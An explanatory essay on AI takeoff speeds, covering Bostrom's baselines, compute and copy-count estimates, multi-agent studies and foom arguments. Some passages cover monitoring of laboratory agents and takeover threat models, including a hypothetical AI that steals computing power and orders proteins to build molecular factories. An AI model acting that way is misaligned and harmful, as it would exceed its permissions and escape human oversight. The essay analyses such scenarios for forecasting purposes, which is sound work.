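# How fast AI could go from human-level ability to more than all of humanity combined

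## What "more capable than all of humanity" means and how the speed is measured

AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

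Suppose a laboratory has an AI system that does any work at a computer as well as one human expert. Estimates of how long it would then take AI to outdo everyone alive combined range from days to decades. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how AI research works. But people also use the same name for different things they are timing, so two estimates can look contradictory when they aren't measuring the same thing.

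### Bostrom's baselines

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) plots the ability of the most advanced AI system over time and marks three levels on the curve. The first, the human baseline, is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. Bostrom fixes it as of 2014, so it doesn't rise if people later become more capable. A takeoff begins when a machine reaches this baseline. The laboratory's expert-level system is already past it, since a representative adult is not an expert. The second level, the civilization baseline, is the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity, also as of 2014. The third is strong superintelligence, which Bostrom describes as "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". The takeoff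 ends only at this third level, so AI would overtake humanity as a whole partway through a takeoff in his sense.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He bases the cut-offs on what people could do in the time available. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and train new experts. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones. In a fast one, the outcome would depend on preparations people had already made.

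The vertical axis of Bostrom's curve has no unit. He models the speed of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement, and he concedes that the formula remains qualitative until somebody specifies how to quantify intelligence. The same progress can look like an explosion on one scale and a straight line on another. A reader gave an example in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group commentary on this chapter. A computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as smart by that measure, but it may be able to predict the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead.

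### Three readings of "more than humanity"

Comparing a machine with all of humanity adds a further ambiguity, because "more capable" can mean at least three things.

"More capable than all of humanity" can mean that AI systems do more mental work in a year than all people do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, uses a model that can forecast when this will happen, for example by estimating the year in which AI's cognitive output exceeds that of ten billion humans. The phrase can also mean that AI gets better results than the best specialists in every field. Or it can mean that AI could win a conflict against everybody else. Writers on takeoff call this a decisive strategic advantage, which *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines as a technological and general lead large enough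 for complete world domination.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a company ran ten billion copies of a model with the skills of an ordinary office professional, their combined output would exceed humanity's. But if a leading mathematician could prove theorems that the copies couldn't, even working together, AI would not be better in every field. The copies might also lose a conflict, because people could cut off the electricity to their data centres. A different system could be better than the best human in every field, but a single copy running at human speed would produce only as much as one very gifted worker.

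Davidson thinks output and power go together in practice, and that AI able to replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. This is his judgment, not a result of his model, which he says cannot predict when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion or deception. An AI might also be able to defeat humanity while falling short of it in most fields and in total output. Another participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* suggested that an AI could take control without general intelligence if it were very good at one thing civilization depends on, such as warfare or financial trading, and could outwit the people trying to stop it.

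### Which humanity, and how many machines

Bostrom's levels are fixed, but people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. Suppose humanity in 2014 scores 100 on some scale of total ability, and AI assistance raises the score to 200. An AI system whose ability doubles every year passes 100 a year before it passes 200. If the ability of people with their tools also doubles every year, a system that starts behind never catches up. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an online essay, compares AI with a rising level of this kind. It argues that slightly weaker machines will already be in use by the time anyone has an ultraintelligent machine, so the new machine's advantage over humanity and those machines combined will be modest.

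If the baseline is "humanity with its tools" and those tools include every AI system in use, AI can never exceed it, because the total contains the AI. One can instead measure how much humans still add. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, does this for AI research, which it counts as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could reach that point and still lose half its speed without its human researchers, because people working with AI may contribute a lot even when people without AI would be far slower than AI alone. Planned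 Obsolescence estimates that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

The other choice is whether to count one system or all of them. Bostrom's curve follows the single most advanced system. Davidson considers what AI systems can do collectively, and allows that many narrow programs working together might do the job of one general one. If ten companies each run AI that does a fifth as much intellectual work as humanity, AI as a whole does twice as much as humanity, but no company's system has reached the civilization baseline. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Bostrom's book, attacked the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world. Someone who shares his doubt can still expect AI in total to overtake humanity. The choice matters even more when asking who would win a conflict,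 since ten rival systems might not act together.

### Computing power and effective compute

How capable an AI system is and how much work it can do depend on two separate uses of computing power, training and running. To train each new model, a company carries out a long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. This determines how capable each copy is. Running a model means putting the finished product to work. Every working copy needs a share of the available chips, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

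In Davidson's terms, AI can "perform" a task once it is good enough at it, but can "automate" the task only when there are enough chips to run copies in place of every person now doing it. A laboratory could therefore have AI that can perform all cognitive work some time before AI could take over all of that work.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability that a given quantity of calculation yields. It rises when researchers find better methods, even if nobody buys another chip. In Davidson's illustration, one arithmetic operation spent on training with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. Multiplying computing power by this efficiency gives effective compute. For the largest training run, Davidson writes it as a product:

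effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If each of the three factors doubles, effective compute grows eightfold. Better software raises effective compute even if the stock of chips stays the same, which is why some researchers think a takeoff could continue for a while on better algorithms alone.

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, which takes ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one a month. Doubling times are useful because they don't require an agreed endpoint, but their meaning depends on what is doubling. Effective compute, for example, is an input, and doubling it does not mean doubling ability by any of the measures above.

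### The ladder of milestones

More recent forecasts replace Bostrom's two baselines with a series of narrower steps, most of them about AI research. The most detailed set is in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by the AI Futures Project, which also published the AI 2027 scenario.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of an AI company's coding work, so that it can replace the entire coding staff |
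| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All AI research, including the choice of research directions and experiments |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI research, with a lead over the company's best human researcher twice as large as that person's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional |

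Unlike an Automated Coder (AC), a SAR must have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to pick which experiments to run and learn the right lessons from them. The lowest milestone used to be the "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined as an AI that could run on 5% of the company's computing budget, in 30 times as many copies as the company had human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An AC only has to be able to replace the coding staff, with no set speed or number of copies.

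The higher milestones concern general ability, and the AI Futures Project warns that its model translates research skill into general skill only very roughly. None of the five definitions refers to humanity's combined ability. An ASI is better in every or nearly every field, but it could still produce less than humanity does if too few copies were running. A forecast of ASI is therefore not a forecast of AI reaching the civilization baseline, still less Bostrom's strong superintelligence.

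The schools of thought start and stop their clocks at different places on this scale. Bostrom, whose book makes the case for a sudden takeoff, times one system from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. Those who expect automated research to do most of the work start later. The AI Futures Project measures from AC or from SAR up to ASI, and its simulations range from a takeoff of months to an explosion that fizzles out until the company gets more computing power. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* measures an amount of progress instead, a decade's worth of algorithmic improvement in a year or less. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.)

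Davidson, who argues that progress is continuous, mainly measures an earlier period than Bostrom does, from AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median length of that period in his simulations is about three years, while his best guess for the next one, from AGI to superintelligence, is less than a year. Bostrom's period starts near where Davidson's three years end, so those three years are not directly comparable to Bostrom's days.

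Other estimates, including those from people who expect slow change, are based on economic growth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, defines takeoff speed as the rate at which the world economy grows once human-level AI is a mature technology. By its account, Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, while a sceptic expects doublings to take years or longer. Economic growth is easier to measure than intelligence, but Davidson objects that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere delay the effect on output. Slow economic growth would therefore not prove that the AI was improving slowly.

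### Continuous progress can be fast

A takeoff can be continuous without being slow, though people often treat the two as the same claim. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows the trend people would have expected from past progress, with no single project getting far ahead of all earlier ones. Its example is the generative adversarial network, a type of image-making program. These programs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic colour ones by late 2018. The progress took about four years, and every paper along the way made small improvements on the one before and used more computing power.

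*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates the two questions in the same way, and the views it attributes to well-known writers show that the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. It describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion with no discontinuity around human-level AI. On this view, growth keeps accelerating, but the economy still goes through complete doublings that take about a year each. The paper describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, as expecting both an explosion and a discontinuity. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow, if a missing insight lifted AI from well below human level to human level in a week and further progress then took decades.

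The labels can also mislead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a "soft" takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, a soft takeoff would take one to ten years, and Bostrom would call most of that range moderate. A continuous takeoff can still leave power unevenly spread. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* points out that rifles improved gradually, yet the nations that could afford to manufacture them held a large strategic advantage over those that could not.

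## From one human-level system to the output of millions of people: copies, speed and shared learning

A company that trains a human-level AI system can put a large number of copies to work as soon as training ends, because training takes much more computation than running the finished model, and the same chips can do both. Planned Obsolescence estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run GPT-4, its 2023 model, on about 300,000 tasks at once. GPT-4 was well short of human level at most work, but the same calculation applies to a human-level model.

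Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a machine could outdo a human mind. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. In Bostrom's example, a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human's would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

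Making copies leads most directly to the collective form. A company can also make each copy faster by giving it more chips. Neither step improves quality, which requires a better model. A leading mathematician might therefore still prove theorems that the copies couldn't, however many there were and however fast they ran.

AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that quality could rise quickly too, because human ability may cover only a small part of the possible range. In chess and Go, it took only years to go from the first programs that matched the best players to programs so strong that human advice no longer helped them. Games may be a poor guide, since a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won, and most work has no such score. The calculation below keeps quality at human level and estimates only how much work the copies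 could do.

### Counting the copies

Computer scientists measure calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word.

Suppose a company trains its model with 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the finished model needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The training hardware performs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so it can run the finished model at about 58 million tokens per second. If a copy of the model working at human speed processes ten tokens per second, the hardware can run about 5.8 million copies. Running 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as about 24 million people on a 40-hour week.

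Another assumption is that the world's workforce is about 3.6 billion people. That is about 150 times the 24 million, so matching it would take a little over seven doublings.

Each of these inputs is an assumption. The table compares them with Planned Obsolescence's figures for GPT-4, which are outside estimates and now old. The last two columns give the values of each input that would multiply or divide the number of workers by ten.

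| Input | Assumed here | Estimate for GPT-4 | For 240 million workers | For 2.4 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training run (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Length of training run | 100 days | 4 months | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Tokens per second per thinker | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

A tenfold change in any one input therefore cuts the shortfall to about 15 (four doublings) or raises it to about 1,500 (between ten and eleven doublings). If two inputs are ten times more favourable, the copies nearly match the world's workforce, and if three are, they exceed it about sevenfold. The workforce figure also depends on whom one counts. If only a tenth of the world's workers did jobs that a computer could do, the shortfall against that group would be 15.

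These inputs are linked, however. A company that can afford a larger training run usually trains a larger model, which costs more to run. Planned Obsolescence assumed that each new GPT generation would have ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and ten times as much training data. Training would then take 100 times as much calculation and generating each token would take ten times as much, so the number of copies would grow only tenfold. Its projection, made before GPT-5 existed, therefore rose from hundreds of thousands of simultaneous tasks for GPT-4 to millions for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6. By the same rule, a training run ten times larger than the one in the table would support only about three times as many workers, leaving a shortfall of a factor of 47 instead of 15.

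The rule also casts some doubt on the assumed 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. If we use it to scale up from GPT-4, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP needs nearly 6 × 10¹² FLOP per token, and the hardware can run only two million thinkers. A company can avoid much of that extra computation by training a smaller model on more data. The compute needed per token is therefore partly a design choice, and it matters as much for the number of thinkers as the size of the training run does.

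The figure of ten tokens per second is the hardest input to estimate. It comes from Planned Obsolescence's definition of expert-level AI, in which computing each token does as much useful work as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. A model that needs ten times as many tokens to reach the expert's answer falls short of this definition, and the same hardware can then do the work of only a tenth as many experts. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee cheap work.

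How long seven doublings take depends on how fast computing power and software improve. According to AISafety.info, if effective compute grows tenfold every year, going from the equivalent of one human to the equivalent of all humans takes only a decade. Starting from 24 million workers, the same rate would close the gap in just over two years. That estimate is probably too short, because it assumes all the growth goes into running more copies of the same model, and companies would want to spend much of it on training better ones. On the other hand, the calculation counts only the hardware behind a single training run. If ten companies each had a cluster of that size, their AI systems together would need to grow 15-fold to close the gap.

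### AI research needs far fewer workers

AI research employs very few people compared with the world economy. If a leading company had 3,000 researchers and engineers, the 24 million AI workers in the example would give it 8,000 for each human employee. Even if that figure of 24 million is 1,000 times too high, the remaining 24,000 would still outnumber the staff eight to one. Planned Obsolescence describes a scenario in which OpenAI goes from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions, roughly a 100,000-fold increase, and compares it to going from 1,000 people to the entire US workforce.

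Once AI has the necessary skills, it can supply most of the labour in AI research well before it can supply most of the labour in the world. This conclusion doesn't require any of the inputs to be accurate to within a factor of ten. Research would not necessarily go 8,000 times faster, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments and the copies would be competing for the same chips.

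A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. In Planned Obsolescence's example, the hardware for ten million AIs at human speed could instead run one million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times. With the inputs assumed above, the company could run 58,000 copies at a hundred times human speed, and each would do a year's thinking in less than four days. Higher speed helps when every step depends on the one before, as in a long proof or the search for a fault in a program. Extra copies are little use for such work, because they would have to wait for the previous step to finish.

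The exchange isn't quite even, because chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together, so very fast answers cost more per token. Fast thinking also doesn't shorten anything that happens outside the model. If a training experiment takes a week, a model thinking at a hundred times human speed could do almost two years of thinking before the result arrives. Some results take longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example that even very capable AI can't find out early what a drug does over decades of use.

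### Shared learning

Each person has to learn a trade separately, so a hospital that needs a hundred surgeons needs a hundred people to be trained. An AI company pays for training once, and every copy has the resulting skill. The copies even use the same stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Planned Obsolescence points out that the hardware wouldn't have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of GPT-4's weights. It doesn't need them, because a single stored set can serve many tasks at once.

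Most current models stop learning in this sense when training ends. A copy can still use its context, meaning the text it has been given and has written so far, and it can keep notes. But if it finds a fault in a software library during a task, the information doesn't reach the other copies unless somebody passes on its notes or the company includes a record of the work in the next round of training.

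With continual learning, the model would keep updating its weights from its work. If every copy received every update, the 5.8 million thinkers in the example would accumulate about 16,000 years of working experience each day. Thousands of copies would be learning the same lesson, however, so the benefit would be much smaller than that of 16,000 years of varied experience. New training can also damage skills a model already has. And if the model learned something false, the error would reach every copy at once, whereas a person's mistake usually misleads only a few colleagues.

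A company could instead let each copy learn separately. The copies would come to differ in what they knew and perhaps in the mistakes they made, which is useful when they check one another's work. But each would need its own set of weights, and the hardware would run out of memory long before it could hold 5.8 million sets, unless engineers could store each copy's changes as a small addition to a common set. Pooling the lessons allows many more copies to run, but it also keeps them alike, which is a weakness when they work together.

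### One agent or many

In the calculation so far, doubling the number of copies always doubles the work done. Researchers have tested this on a small scale with AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps, often using tools such as a web browser. The useful comparisons give the single agent as much computing power as the team, since otherwise the team may do better only because it has more computing power.

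*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with various teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts in a chain. The members of each team shared a thinking-token budget equal to the single agent's. In some teams, a planner split the question into steps for others to solve, while in others, two agents answered and then criticised each other. With only 100 thinking tokens, too few for any useful reasoning, the teams often did better. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best, and it used fewer tokens.

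Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something relevant, but it can't contain more information about the answer than the material it was made from. An agent that has C could always write M itself and then answer as the team would have, so with ideal reasoning it can do no worse.

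Real models don't reason ideally. They overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so by Tran and Kiela's argument, a team can outperform a single agent when dividing up the material helps its members notice what the single agent would miss. The theorem also doesn't cover copies that start with different information. Future copies might lose less information if they could exchange their internal calculations directly instead of summarising them in words, though even a perfect message would leave the recipient knowing no more than the sender.

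How well a team of agents does compared with a single agent depends heavily on the type of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and 260 combinations of model, task and team. It kept the total number of reasoning rounds equal, which is a looser match than equal tokens. The teams scored 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied enormously.

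In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63%, against 35% for a single agent. One member could read news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

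Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern held for stronger models, teams would help least on the tasks a human-level system does best. But the strongest models in the study were GPT-5 and others from 2025, and newer models may coordinate better.

Teams of copies also repeat each other's work. Kim and colleagues report that more than one agent did between 41% and 50% of subtasks, but elsewhere they define the same measure as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so it is only a rough indication of duplication. Their figures for token use are more useful here, and show that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. If this applied to all 24 million AI workers in the example, their output would fall to that of between 4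 and 15 million people working separately. The world's workforce would then produce between about 230 and 900 times as much as the AI workers, up from 150 times. A company with 3,000 researchers would still have the equivalent of more than a thousand AI workers for each of them. However, these teams had at most four agents, and we can't safely assume that the extra tokens needed per agent would stay the same in teams of thousands.

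### Shared mistakes

When copies of one model are wrong, they are often wrong in the same way. There is a standard formula for how much this matters when many of them estimate the same quantity. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, five copies are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and 5.8 million copies are worth about ten. The formula doesn't apply to copies working on different problems. A million copies can prepare a million tax returns without ever needing to disagree with each other.

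Discussion among copies can make shared mistakes more common. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The debaters were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly different from a simple vote among separate answers using a similar number of tokens. But they ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies answering separately. Anyone who took unanimity as evidence of a right answer would have been misled far more often after a debate.

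Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of when discussion helps. In each round, let g be the chance that a copy with the wrong answer switches to the right one, and h the chance that a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one. Discussion lowers average accuracy whenever the copies start out right more often than

g / (g + h)

If g is 30% and h is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Copies that begin at 60% improve to 66% after one round, but copies that begin at 80% drop to 78%. The model is crude because it assumes that a copy is equally likely to switch no matter how many others disagree with it.

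In a second experiment, five copies had a reason to talk because each held different private evidence pointing to the right answer. They also saw shared evidence pointing to a wrong one. After debating, they chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 8% when they voted without discussion. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, and a single copy that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five copies mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases. This result comes from one small, weak model, so it is weak evidence of how a human-level system would behave, but it illustrates how much knowledge can be lost when copies have to share it through conversation.

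Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. Teams can look better than they are when they are compared with a single answer from one agent. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, but a vote among five separate attempts was right 74.7% of the time. Across the studies that included this stricter kind of comparison, teams scored about four percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of whether teams help, so the average doesn't describe the whole field.

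Teams are more likely to succeed when their members have different information, when something outside the model can check their work, or when they use different models that make different mistakes. AI research often allows outside checks, since a researcher can run a program or an experiment and see whether it works. Copies can test thousands of separate ideas this way. Choosing which ideas deserve an expensive test is harder to divide up, and if all the copies share a blind spot, their choices could set a company back by months.

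### How many agents laboratories already run

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to figures it published in September and reported in CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Running continuously, 30,000 agents work as many hours as about 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. The worked example still has about 190 thinkers for each of these agents.

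The 30,000 agents can't be counted as 30,000 researchers. Some may be waiting for a program to finish, and Anthropic says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the research the company measured. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR reported in November 2026 that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration it found came from their use of AI as a research assistant.

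People can't follow so many agents closely. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly one every 80 seconds for each agent if the two figures cover the same work. Automated monitors check every action before it happens. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system searches the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and that people examine about 50 of the most serious.

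Human attention also limits how much the agents can produce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people must still do 5% of the work at their old pace, the job can go at most 20 times faster, however many copies do the rest. Anthropic has described a possible future in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. To match 10,000 people, the company's staff could do no more than 1% of the work each project used to take, and to match 100,000, no more than 0.1%.

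## The view that a new design could cross the gap in days or months

Copying a model multiplies the work AI can do, but each copy is only as clever as the original. Some writers think AI's cleverness could rise so fast that the number of copies would hardly matter, an idea called "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critic's essay, gives the example of AI going from the capability of a single human to that of human civilization in days or hours.

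*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of a machine that far surpasses every human intellect. Good thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be than the last. Suppose a machine designs a successor 1% better than itself, the successor designs one 0.5% better, and the improvement halves each time. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would be more than about 2% better than the first.

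### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The central question in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is how much ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it already has to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

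The uranium example shows that the delay before an investment produces a return can matter as much as the size of the return, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that needs a new chip factory waits years for its return, whereas one that finds a fault in its own software might get it the same day.

He describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so an amount of work w yields a gain of only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting it raises the next gain to only 6.915, and later gains rise just as slowly. In a "combustion", the return is slightly above break-even, as it has been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In an "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals far more computing power. It then becomes clever enough to design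 proteins, orders them from online laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories, which make much faster processors.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's formula for the speed of improvement expresses the same idea:

dI/dt = O / R

In this equation, I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. The equation can show how intelligence would grow under different assumptions, but it can't predict a date.

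Suppose the system does its own design work, so that effort is proportional to its ability (O = cI), and recalcitrance stays constant. Then

dI/dt = (c/R) I, which gives I(t) = I₀ e^(ct/R)

where I₀ is the starting ability. This is exponential growth. If ability starts at 1 and c/R is 1 per year, it doubles every 8.3 months.

Now suppose improvement also gets easier as the system gets smarter, with R = R₀/I. Then

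dI/dt = (c/R₀) I², which gives I(t) = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t/R₀)

With the same starting values, ability doubles after six months, again after another three months, and again six weeks later. At the end of the year, the formula gives infinity. A real machine would reach physical limits before then, but its growth just before reaching them could be extremely fast. In the formula, going from 100 to 1,000 times the starting ability takes just over three days.

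The table shows how much the result depends on recalcitrance. In every row, ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year.

| How recalcitrance changes as ability rises | Type of growth | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to ability | Linear | 999 years |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| Falls slightly (R = R₀/I^0.1) | Without bound in finite time | 5.0 years |
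| Falls in inverse proportion (R = R₀/I) | Without bound in finite time | Just under 1 year |

Even if growth becomes infinite in finite time, reaching that point can take a long time. If the initial rate were a tenth as high, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger. A takeoff of days therefore requires a high initial rate or a steep fall in recalcitrance, and is more plausible with both.

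Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is likely to fall, but *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives reasons for doubt. Returns often diminish as people put more total effort into optimizing a system. Computing has become exponentially cheaper, but manufacturers have also put in rapidly growing effort, so the trend doesn't show that improvement got easier.

People do almost all the design work at first. If they supply a constant effort H and the system adds cI, the total is H + cI, and the two contributions are equal when I = H/c. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the stage at which the system supplies much of its own optimization power. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he expects a feedback loop of self-improvement to drive further progress from that point. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

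In this formula, the pace of work rises smoothly with the system's ability, without a jump at the crossover. A system at a tenth of the crossover level adds 10% to the pace, and one at ten times that level makes work go 11 times as fast as it would with people alone. Observers could see the change coming, unless the system's ability rose very quickly for some other reason.

### Three routes to a sudden jump

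One possible reason is that researchers already have most of the parts of a powerful AI but lack an idea that would make them work together. Adding that idea could improve the system more than years of work on the separate parts had.

A new design would have a more sudden effect if there were a hardware overhang, meaning that the world already had far more chips than the design needs. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI, and a new design does the same work with a hundredth of the computation. The company can run 100,000 copies as soon as the software is ready. It can use up this surplus only once, and after that it has to buy more chips or improve the software again.

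The last route is for a system to rewrite its own learning process. An AI that improved its learning algorithm could then learn everything faster, including how to improve the algorithm further. Learning chemistry, by contrast, doesn't give a person a better brain for learning physics. The three routes could also happen in sequence, with an insight producing the system, spare chips letting it run at scale, and the system then redesigning itself.

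### Byrnes's brain-like design

Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, makes the most detailed recent case that AI research is missing an insight. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, which he thinks together form one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Someone learning to operate a new remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. An AI of this kind could likewise learn a new job without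 engineers or other AIs having to adapt it.

LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which Byrnes thinks makes them useful quickly but naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would look unimpressive for a long time, and by the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that AI 2027 envisions for the same gap. He expects it to take two years at most in calendar time, and doesn't rule out that a single training run could do it in a week.

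He also guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI and run it at human speed. Training it would take a thousandth of the computation that companies used for LLMs in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison. The training hardware in the last section's example could do 50,000 times as much computation in 100 days. If these guesses are right, the data centres built for LLMs have already created an enormous hardware overhang.

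In this scenario, takeoff would be fast even without self-improvement. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would be so low that an ordinary research team could supply all the optimization power needed. Byrnes thinks that an AI able to do excellent AI research would already be close to superintelligence, so its help would speed up only the last part of the process.

All of these numbers are guesses. Byrnes also declines to argue for his premise that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. He expected them to remain ordinary productivity tools, like code editors. That looks less likely now that Anthropic runs tens of thousands of agents on research and engineering.

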